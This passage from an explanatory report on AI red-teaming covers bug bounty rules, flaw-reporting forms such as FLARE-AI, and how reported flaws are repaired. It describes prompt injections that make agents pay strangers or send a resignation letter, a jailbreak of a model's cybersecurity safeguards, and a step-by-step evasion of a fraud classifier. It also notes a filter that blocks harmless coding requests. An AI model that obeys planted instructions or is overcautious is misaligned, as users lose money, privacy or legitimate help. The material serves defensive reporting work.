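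A bounty programme usually pays only for new findings, but novelty has no bearing on how dangerous a finding is. A weakness the company has known about for a year is still a vulnerability if nobody has repaired it, and a second report may show that attackers are likely to find it too. An attack that testers fail to reproduce may also be real, since they may have tried too few times. An internal red team should therefore record known and unreliable attacks even where a bounty programme would reject them.

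### Three findings put to the tests

The table shows how the tests apply to a photograph that an image classifier misreads once, a repeatable way to evade the fraud classifier, and an agent that discloses private data.

| Test | Misread photograph | Repeatable evasion | Disclosure by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates a policy or intended use | Not if the developer expects some errors of this kind | Yes | Yes |
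| A realistic attacker can cause it | No attacker is involved | Yes, within the threat model | Yes, if planted text can trigger it |
| Reproducible | Perhaps, but only for this photograph | Yes, for many payments | Depends on how often it happens in repeated runs |
| Has a consequence | Usually a slight one | Stolen goods | Loss of privacy |
| New | Of little importance | If the company does not know the method | If the company does not know the cause |
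| Likely result | Ordinary error | Vulnerability | Vulnerability, and an incident once real data leaks |

A single misread photograph may be minor, but a classifier that misreads photographs of one group of people far more often than those of others has a flaw, even if nobody is attacking it. Some errors are unacceptable the first time they occur. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from failures that must never happen to failures that matter only in very large numbers, and they think each failure has to be placed on that range case by case.

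The $610 payment that the engine got past the fraud classifier is reproducible, but alone it is only one missed payment. The finding is much stronger if the same changes (a lower amount and a collection point near the cardholder's home) also work for other stolen cards. Google drew the same distinction for fake reviews on Google Maps, where a technique for shifting ratings without detection qualified for a reward but a report that one business probably had fake ratings did not. For models, Google's abuse rules accepted cases in which an attacker can reliably make a security control misclassify something and gain from it, which describes the fraud evasion well.

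The company could not dismiss this evasion by pointing to its overall error rate. Suppose it promises to miss no more than 5% of fraudulent payments. In a month with 10,000 such payments, fraudsters use the new method for 100, and 60 get through. If the classifier misses 4% of the other 9,900, it misses 456 overall, or about 4.6%. That is within the promised limit, but the new method works 60% of the time, and more fraudsters may soon adopt it.

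Whether a disclosure counts as a vulnerability can depend on its cause. If a planted email makes a refund assistant send one customer's purchase history to another, an attacker can exploit the flaw. If the assistant attaches the wrong file without being manipulated, the customer loses just as much privacy, but a programme limited to attacks may reject the report. In a test with invented customers, both findings are potential disclosures. Once a real customer's data has reached a stranger, the company has an incident regardless of the cause.

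### What OpenAI and Google accept

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts prompt injections in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" but no minimum rate and no attacker, so an agent that sends the wrong file unprompted might qualify.

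OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and there are clear, separate steps to fix it.

The Safety programme widened what OpenAI would pay for. Under earlier rules for its Security Bug Bounty, OpenAI excluded safety problems in models because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and sent those reports to a separate form. The rewards for safety findings are still much smaller, which gives researchers who can do both kinds of work a good financial reason to look for conventional bugs. SecurityWeek reported a maximum of $7,500 in the Safety programme, for consistently reproducible and severe problems with recommended repairs. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top payout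 for security bugs to $172,000 including bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, since an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Deciding whether the true rate reaches 50% is harder, and OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many runs to use. With ten runs and a pass mark of five successes, an attack that works 40% of the time would wrongly pass 37% of the time, and one that works 50% of the time would wrongly fail 38% of the time.

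The rule is reasonable for deciding which reports to pay for, but it is a poor way to decide which weaknesses to repair because it can also exclude dangerous attacks. If an injected email works on one agent in ten, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people can expect about 100 victims. Many successful attacks from the public competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models, so a threshold this high could exclude much of what skilled attackers find.

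Google's main criterion is harm to someone other than the person using the model. Under its former abuse rules, it accepted three of the four listed kinds of prompt attack: hidden injections that change a victim's account or assets, injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions about victims, and the extraction of a system prompt that contains sensitive information. It excluded the fourth, using a product to produce forbidden or false content in one's own session, which covers most jailbreaks.

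In October 2025 Google moved AI findings to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that people should report unsafe content through each product's feedback function, which records the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need this information to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems among the excluded subjects. But the programme pays its highest reward, $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and it also accepts leaks of sensitive information. The exclusion therefore seems to cover injections that only affect the content of a response. The refund attack would probably qualify for a reward if it worked on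 a Google agent.

### Narrow or broad scope

After the first year of its bounties for generative AI, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on others is hard to assess. Staff also struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters in a programme that rewards the first reporter. Finally, a model may have unlimited jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. Tools that generate jailbreaks automatically make the second problem worse, because a company that paid for every prompt from a Rainbow Teaming run would pay for the same discovery many times.

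Sorting reports has also become more work. In that first year, Google received just over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led to a fix. Its main vulnerability programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. The average report is three times as long, partly because AI agents now write reports too. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

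These figures show that bad reports take a lot of work to handle, but they are weaker evidence for a narrow definition. The open-source programme was already limited to software vulnerabilities, and it still received the invalid reports. Better checks on each report, such as requiring a demonstration that the company can run automatically, might save more work than a shorter list of permitted subjects.

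A broad definition covers harm that involves no attacker, such as bias or an agent that confuses two customers. It also means reporters don't have to work out a company's categories before they write. Longpre and colleagues accept every flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident at intake, and sort them afterwards. They expect to miss fewer real problems this way, but they have to collect more structured information from each reporter. Google is less opposed to this approach than its rules suggest. It acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm, reported that researchers kept asking for a wider scope, and planned grants for some of them to study excluded subjects.

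A company can resolve much of the dispute by accepting every report of harm but paying only for findings it can compare and verify. Unpaid reports may then get less attention. In its earlier security rules, OpenAI promised timely repair of confirmed vulnerabilities, but for model problems it promised only that reports submitted through the right form would let its researchers improve the model.

A company can also pay for jailbreaks if it defines success precisely enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. This avoids Google's difficulties with impact and duplicates, because the company chooses the harm in advance and awards the prize only to the first successful entry. OpenAI runs such campaigns occasionally,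 participants must apply, and the campaigns cover only the kinds of harm OpenAI has thought to include.

### The 2024 proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure

In software security, researchers commonly report a vulnerability to the company privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Cattell and colleagues proposed a similar process for flaws in AI models, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Intent covers what the developer means the model to do and measures of how well it should do it. Scope sets the limits, including known weaknesses that the developer does not expect to fix within a year.

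One argument for counting more than security vulnerabilities is that trust and bias matter to the people a model affects, even when an attacker has nothing to exploit. Someone who learns that a supposedly unbiased model works badly for their group may need to use it differently, and its developer should have a chance to correct it. Another argument is that a few wrong outputs prove little about a model that everyone expects to make mistakes, so a report has to meet a statistical standard.

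Suppose a customer sends the fraud-detection company 20 legitimate payments from one town that the classifier blocked, and claims that the classifier discriminates against the town. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments everywhere, and the town makes 50,000 legitimate payments a month, about 50 wrong blocks a month would be normal there, and the customer may have collected 20 of them. But if the 20 came from a random sample of 1,000 legitimate payments from the town, the rate would be 2%, 20 times the usual figure and strong evidence of a flaw.

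Under the proposal, the developer publishes a model card (a document that describes a model and its uses) for the whole system, stating its intent and scope. A reporter submits sample inputs with the outputs the system should not have produced and explains how they contradict the card. The developer first checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent. The developer may reject a report because the samples are biased or too few.

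Cattell and colleagues would let the reporter appeal any rejection to an independent panel. The developer is often the only party with enough data to settle the dispute, so the panel could examine confidential figures that the developer would not show to the reporter. Cattell and colleagues also want software to check submitted samples automatically, and to recheck them on later versions of the model in case an old flaw returns. They expected the panel's power over developers to be controversial.

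A more basic weakness is that the developer writes the document that everyone uses to judge its model. A company that promises little and lists many exclusions will have few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues themselves describe the model card for one of Mistral's models, which other developers adapt and build into their own systems, as too sparse for their process. Their partial remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once a set share of users or number of deployments relies on the model for it, even if the developer never intended that use.

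*FLARE-AI* defines flaws more broadly, including violations of implicit policies. Leaked customer data could therefore be reported even if the company's documentation never mentioned privacy. But someone has to decide which policies are implicit, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw involves a choice about acceptable behaviour, which other people may dispute.

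## What does a vulnerability report contain, and where does it go?

A vulnerability report has to let people who were not at the test reproduce the failure, judge how much harm it could do and look for its cause. Those people may work for the model's developer, for a company that built a product on the model, or for an organisation that coordinates repairs among several companies. Even a good report may achieve little if it reaches only one of these organisations.

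### What the recipient needs to know

The table lists the main fields and what a recipient does with each.

| Field | Use to the recipient |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Repeat the test on the same model, because a closely related version may respond differently |
| Access route | Find the right product, with its own filters and instructions |
| Settings | Recreate the conditions, such as the temperature, the system prompt, an agent's tools or a classifier's threshold |
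| Threat model | Decide whether a real attacker could do the same |
| Steps to reproduce | Repeat the attack from the same starting point |
| Trials and successes | Know how often the attack works and how many tries a fair check needs |
| Evidence | Confirm that the failure happened and that the judge was right |
| Consequence | Decide how urgent the repair is |
| Other systems affected | Warn other developers and users |
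| Public disclosure | Know whether attackers may already have the method |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a report needs more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, and has modes such as extended thinking. People use it through Anthropic's website, an API (an interface for other software) or products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers also want the user's location, because the applicable law may depend on it. Most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

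Users of an online service often cannot see which version they are using. The date, time and session identifier help because the developer can use them to find the original conversation in its records.

The number of trials matters most when an attack works only occasionally. "Three successes" could mean three out of three or three out of 3,000. Without both numbers, staff might try a rare attack ten times, see it fail and reject a true report. Longpre and colleagues compared forms on many categories of information, including how widespread or frequent a problem is, but not on the number of trials.

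It also helps to describe what the system should have done, as academic researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues. A guess at the cause can be useful if the reporter labels it as one. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a failure comes from the training data, the system prompt or something else.

### A hypothetical report on the fraud classifier

The following sample report is hypothetical. It describes the attack on the fraud classifier from the running example, and the results of the follow-up tests are invented.

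| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A fraudster with a stolen card can often get a blocked purchase accepted by lowering the amount, buying in the afternoon and collecting the goods near the cardholder's home. |
| Model and version | Fraud classifier 4.2, with the payment rules of 1 September 2026. |
| Access route | Payment interface of a test copy of the complete system. The testers saw scores and decisions but had no access to the parameters. |
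| Settings | The system blocks payments that score 0.5 or more. Account histories come from the test snapshot of 1 September. |
| Threat model | The attacker wants goods worth at least $600, can change the amount, hour and delivery address, and can make 200 attempts. The attacker sees every score, which a real fraudster usually would not. |
| Expected behaviour | The system blocks the purchase. |
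| Steps to reproduce | 1. Restore the snapshot. 2. Submit test payment 173, for $900 at 03:00. The system scores it at 0.91 and blocks it. 3. Restore the snapshot again. 4. Submit the same payment for $610 at 14:00, with delivery to the collection point nearest the cardholder's home. The system scores it at 0.43 and accepts it. |
| Trials and successes | The search succeeded on attempt 37, and five repeats all scored 0.43. The testers then made the same three changes to 200 other fraudulent purchases of $700 to $1,200, drawn at random from those the system blocks. It accepted 118 (59%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 66%). When the testers changed only the amount and hour, it accepted 31 of the 200 (16%). |
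| Evidence | The attached file contains the original and altered versions of all 201 payments, with the score, decision and time of each test. |
| Consequence | Each accepted purchase loses $610 in goods. The testers do not know whether anyone has used the method on the live system. |
| Other systems affected | Other retailers use version 4.2. The testers have not tried the method on their systems. |
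| Public disclosure | None. The testers have told nobody outside the company. |

Each payment changes the account's history and the day's total, so without a reset to the snapshot, a second payment would start from different features. Drawing the purchases at random kept the testers from raising the success rate by picking ones that resembled the first.

The difference between 59% and 16% suggests that the collection point accounts for much of the effect. This finding gives the developer a place to start, though it does not show how the model uses the address. The testers needed the scores to find the method, but anyone who knows the method can use it without the scores.

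### Why a log or a score is not a report

The engine's log of the same work would contain 437 altered payments, 37 from the search and 400 from the two follow-up tests. With 1,000 features each, that makes 437,000 numbers. The log would include everything needed to repeat the attack, but the recipient would have to find the successful payments and work out which of the changed features the attacker chose and which changed as a result. It would not include any information about the stolen goods or who else uses the model.

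Unsorted machine output takes up time that security staff need for real findings. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-generated reports as overloading security teams. HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng). An engine can safely fill in the version, the settings and the counts, but a person should still confirm the finding, remove duplicates and describe the consequence before sending the report.

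A summary score has the opposite fault. It varies with the test and doesn't help a developer find the payments that get through. In the search, 36 of the 37 attempts failed, so a report could truthfully give the classifier a resistance score of 97%. Its score on the first follow-up test would be 41%.

Severity ratings are more useful because they help a recipient decide what to read first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale rates four things from 0 to 3: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The draft is open for comment until 21 December,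 and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The first rating compares the jailbreak with other available tools, so it can fall as those tools improve, and a recipient who has only the rating cannot update it.

### What twelve reporting systems collect

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers: two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. The others belong to security organisations, public databases, Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The form OpenAI runs through the bounty company Bugcrowd had the fewest fields, 7, and the form for MITRE's ATLAS project had the most, 53.

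A form with more fields does not necessarily collect more kinds of information. One OpenAI form covered 11 of the survey's categories with 7 fields, while the company's separate form for reporting content covered 8 categories with 12 to 15 fields. The number of required fields also varied, from 4 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to between 18 and 20 on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) form.

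Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only three let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's form, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University. Ng reports that HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's form, began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026, so the count of three may now be too high.

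Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know early whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, because that affects which reports they handle first. Only CERT/CC and Google had a field for this information.

The survey describes what the forms contain but doesn't measure how well they work. A short form may bring in more reports, and staff can write back for missing details if the reporter left an address. Longpre and colleagues also chose the categories for the comparison, and their own system, FLARE-AI, covers more of them than any of the 12, though only one more than the OECD's framework (22 versus 21).

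### How FLARE-AI builds a report

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the design of FLARE-AI. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The others came from child-safety groups, security coordinators, incident databases, bounty companies and similar bodies. Most saw early versions and answered questions about them. Security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had already found.

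The main disagreement was over length, as reporters wanted a form short enough to finish and recipients wanted enough detail to act on. In response to other comments, the designers renamed "policy violations" as "potential policy violations", because the original label seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. They added an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model. They also separated harm to individuals from harm to society, since a model's habit of flattering its users may look minor in one conversation but matter a great deal across millions.

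The finished form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

Answering yes to the third question stops the normal process. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the form produces a report of a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Someone who reports that the hypothetical refund assistant obeys planted instructions, before any money has gone missing, would answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The form would then classify the case as a vulnerability and ask about the attacker's access and aims. It would omit those questions if the assistant had only confused two customers.

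The form has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier does not have to be a name. The longest version of the form has 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, a session identifier, statistical measures and evidence files.

FLARE-AI requires only six fields in a report. That is enough for a member of the public who has seen a chatbot give dangerous advice, but not for a red team, because the steps to reproduce the problem and the number of trials are optional. A red team that uses FLARE-AI should treat those fields as compulsory.

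The form then produces a file in JSON-LD, a text format that gives each piece of information a machine-readable label. Links to shared vocabularies define the labels. A program can therefore sort reports by model or type of harm, or convert them to the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use.

The software still depends on what people enter. Longpre and colleagues give an example report based on an attack that extracted part of several OpenAI models through the company's interface. The system field lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the free-text description, the attacker recovered complete parameter matrices from two other models, ada and babbage. Searching the system field for either of those models would not find the report.

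In the last step, the reporter downloads the file and can choose other recipients. FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and databases suited to the report, and is designed to send a copy to each recipient selected. It does not store reports centrally by default, which avoids creating a single collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged that it delivered reports to only a few organisations, which had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced the report file and a list of recipients, and the reporter had to send it. They gave no date for full delivery, and there appears to have been no public announcement of it by late 2026.

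It is also unknown whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. Specialists cited in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* expect that irrelevant reports will be hard to filter out, and say the platform will need backing from bodies with enough authority to validate cases. Routing could make the filtering problem worse, since the system could send one bad report to a dozen organisations.

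### Where reports go

A vulnerability report usually goes first to the organisation that can fix the flaw. Finding the right inbox can take some work, because developers often have two or three for different kinds of problem. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the evaluation organisation Transluce tells developers about serious flaws before telling the public where this is likely to reduce harm.

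Other recipients coordinate repairs or keep records. The table gives the main ones.

| Recipient | Suitable reports | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or operator | Flaws in its own model or product | Investigates and repairs them |
| CERT/CC | Security vulnerabilities in any company's product | Coordinates disclosure among the companies affected |
| CISA | Security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | Coordinates the government's response |
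| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | Collects attack methods and defences |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | Publishes a catalogue |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that news media have covered | Keeps a public record and studies trends |

The hypothetical fraud report should go to the company first. It does not belong in the AI Incident Database, because no incident has occurred and publishing the flaw before the company fixes it would show fraudsters how to evade detection.

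CERT/CC can help when the reporter cannot identify or reach everyone affected. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how a report from FLARE-AI arrives through VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to work with reporters and companies. Specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build other firms' models into their products).

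They can also publish a vulnerability note and assign a CVE number, so that everyone uses the same name for the flaw. CISA pays for the CVE programme. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on coordinating vulnerabilities, called for AI companies to be better represented in the programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*).

Along with reports about flawed models, VINCE carries a large and growing number of reports about flaws that AI has found in ordinary software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse that uses VINCE to disclose software vulnerabilities discovered by AI models.

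### When one flaw concerns several developers

Several companies may build products on the same model and inherit the same weakness. Models from different developers can also fail in similar ways. In the public competition on attacks against agents, attacks collected from one model worked on others. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project, told Carnegie Mellon University that someone who finds a problem in one system doesn't usually check whether other vendors have the same structural weakness.

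Responsibility for fixing a flaw can be divided even within a single product, as with the refund assistant. Its model follows instructions it finds in emails, and only the model's developer can change that behavior by further training. The company that runs the assistant gave it permission to issue refunds and can withdraw that permission within hours. If another firm supplied the software that passes emails to the model, that firm may be able to mark the emails more clearly as untrusted. Each of these companies needs the report, and every other company that uses the same model and software may need it too.

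At present, reporters usually have to send their reports to each affected organisation themselves. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is software intended to do much the same job.

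A reporter who lists other systems should separate those on which the attack worked, those on which it failed and those nobody has tried. The number of trials matters for the failures too, because a few failed attempts on a second model are a weak reason to leave its developer off the list.

Companies also learn about flaws from their own incidents, which outsiders may never see. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, where participants would report security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify the organisations affected, look for recurring failures and write guidance on them, perhaps with reusable tests. The Linux Foundation compares it to NASA's confidential system for collecting aviation safety reports. Companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA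 and Cisco, wrote the draft and invited public comments.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), companies participating in a proposed exchange would have to disclose certain mishaps with agents and keep detailed records of them. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to comply, but would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether they had. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) still described the exchange as a proposal in September.

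### Evidence that is illegal to hold or send

More evidence usually makes a report better, unless the evidence is itself illegal. The main example is child sexual abuse material, which image and video generators can produce. Longpre and colleagues discuss such cases under strict liability, meaning that a person can be guilty whatever they intended. Possessing the material or attaching it to a report may be a crime, even if the sender only wants the developer to fix the model.

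Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database included guidance on child sexual abuse material in its reporting process. Google has a separate channel for reporting illegal content. FLARE-AI blocks the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted named the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain as suitable recipients. They also warned that people describe such cases in different ways, so FLARE-AI now shows its guidance when a reporter selects harm to children or a violation of human rights, as well as sexual content.

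Blocking the report protects the reporter and the recipients, but the developer may never learn about the flaw in its model. Some of the experts proposed a second, sanitised report that would identify the model and the type of risk without including any images, prompts or free text. This would be enough for the developer to start its own investigation with legal advice.

An automated test engine normally logs every response, so a team testing an image generator could have illegal files on its own computers before anyone writes a report. The team needs legal advice on what it may generate and store, and whom it must notify, before it starts the engine.

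## How is a reported vulnerability repaired and retested?

When a vulnerability report arrives, staff check whether the attack works and whether anyone has already reported it. They then rate its severity, choose a repair, test the repaired system and close the report. Software companies have long worked this way, but a flaw in a model complicates most of these steps because the attack may work only some of the time and there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

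Suppose a researcher reports an email that makes the hypothetical refund assistant pay a stranger.

### From receipt to a confirmed finding

The company should first confirm to the reporter that it received the report. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises to do this within three business days, but the policy covers conventional security flaws in the company's systems and excludes adversarial testing of its models. Jailbreak reports go to a separate address.

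Staff then restore the version and settings named in the report and send the email 50 times. The assistant pays the stranger in 30 of the trials, or 60% (95% confidence interval about 46% to 72%). If customers now use a newer version, staff test that too. They can also delete parts of the email one at a time to see which ones the attack needs. If it stops working without a forged message from an administrator, the developers can start by changing how the assistant handles such messages.

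Duplicate reports are hard to recognise, as Google found with jailbreaks. In practice, staff can treat two reports as duplicates if one repair stops both attacks. Until then, they can group similar reports provisionally and keep every email for the retest.

### Why software severity scores fit badly

Security teams commonly score software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw and on the same three kinds of damage as the CVE catalogue, so it handles bias just as badly. CVSS also has no field for an attack's success rate. The base score is meant to stay the same over time, whereas the danger of a jailbreak changes with what attackers can already do with other tools.

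Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a disagreement about how serious a flaw in one of them was. It had launched Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it disabled both for everyone.

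In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, produced the same exploit. These comparisons seem relevant, but they come from a company that wanted its models back on sale. Later that month CNAS (2026), a US think tank, recommended that the government collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond in proportion.

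Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores the same four properties as the Frontier Model Forum's later draft and adds the scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, the level is 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

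Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A company that uses such a scale therefore needs to date its ratings and review them.

Neither draft suits the refund attack, which gives the attacker money instead of hacking ability. The company can estimate the loss directly. If an attacker could send 100 emails before anyone noticed, and the average refund were $80, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.6 × $80 = $4,800. An assistant that could look up payments but not issue refunds might have the same weakness but lose no money, so the company has to rate the deployed system as well as the model.

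### What each repair covers and what it can break

The table compares five repairs. The speeds are rough and exclude the time needed for a full retest.

| Repair | Speed | What it covers | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a feature | Minutes to hours | Every attack that needs the feature | All legitimate use of the feature |
| Narrower tool permissions | Hours to days | Every attack that needs the forbidden action | Legitimate tasks that need the same action |
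| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Some attacks, with no guarantee | Legitimate requests that the new instructions seem to forbid |
| Input or output filter | Seconds for a simple rule, days or weeks for a trained classifier | Attacks similar to the examples behind the filter | Harmless requests that resemble attacks |
| Retraining | Often weeks | Possibly a whole class of attacks, including new wordings | Any of the model's behaviour |

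Narrowing an agent's permissions is often the best repair. The company could have its payment software send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. Because this rule operates outside the model, the wording of an email cannot change it. Customers whose cards have expired would need help from a person, and the rule would not stop an email from extracting another customer's data.

An instruction to ignore commands in customers' emails takes minutes to add, but the model receives it in the same input as the attack and may not follow it. The instruction could also make the assistant ignore a customer's reasonable request, such as to send the receipt to a new address.

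Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier to detect the reported technique, and left the model itself unchanged. The system now sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the ban, though that period also included talks with the government.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Developers told it-daily that the system would not scan source code for unused lines without switching to Opus. BridgeMind, which runs coding tests, reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified that figure, but the drop is plausible if an older model now answers many of the test questions.

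Software can also write filters. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, used one language model to detect harmful responses and another to write a blocking rule from each failure, which took about two seconds. Some rules matched patterns in the text, and others measured similarity in meaning. Rules learned from 260 harmful requests blocked 178 of another 260 (68.5%). In five longer trials, the rules blocked an average of 4.4% of harmless requests.

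Broader rules block more attacks but also more harmless requests. When Slater used only text patterns, the rules blocked 279 of 520 harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Similarity rules alone blocked no harmless requests, but stopped only 36 harmful ones. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made filter, missed 7.9% of the harmful requests but flagged 43% of the harmless ones. All the harmful requests came from AdvBench, where many prompts resemble one another, so automatic rules would probably stop fewer truly new attacks.

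Of these repairs, only retraining changes how the model itself responds to an attack. If it works well, the model may also resist wordings that no filter would detect. But all the model's abilities depend on the same parameters, so retraining it to stop one attack can affect unrelated tasks.

A company can make a quick repair first and slower ones later. It could turn off automatic refunds the same afternoon, restore them a few days later with the card rule in place, and ask the model's developer to include the attack in the next round of training.

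### How OpenAI hardened the Atlas browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update to this agent, which the company released after its automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections.

OpenAI trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and let it practise in a simulator, as it later did with GPT-Red. The records of these practice runs included the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see, so OpenAI had a better chance of finding a flaw before they did.

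In one demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against such attacks, prioritizing those that still succeeded. It released one to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around the model. The company treats this as a continuous process. Staff can also use records of successful attacks to improve monitoring or the model's instructions, and can add techniques they see in real attacks to the next round of training.

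OpenAI's announcement does not give the attack success rate before or after the update, the number of attacks found, or the time between discovery and repair. It also does not say whether the agent became worse at ordinary tasks. The announcement is good evidence that a company can use red teaming to repair a product already in use, but it does not show how much safer Atlas became.

OpenAI reports only "early promise" and expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to check its confirmation requests before it sends an email or buys something. Both precautions limit the damage when the model fails to resist an attack.

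### Retesting the refund assistant

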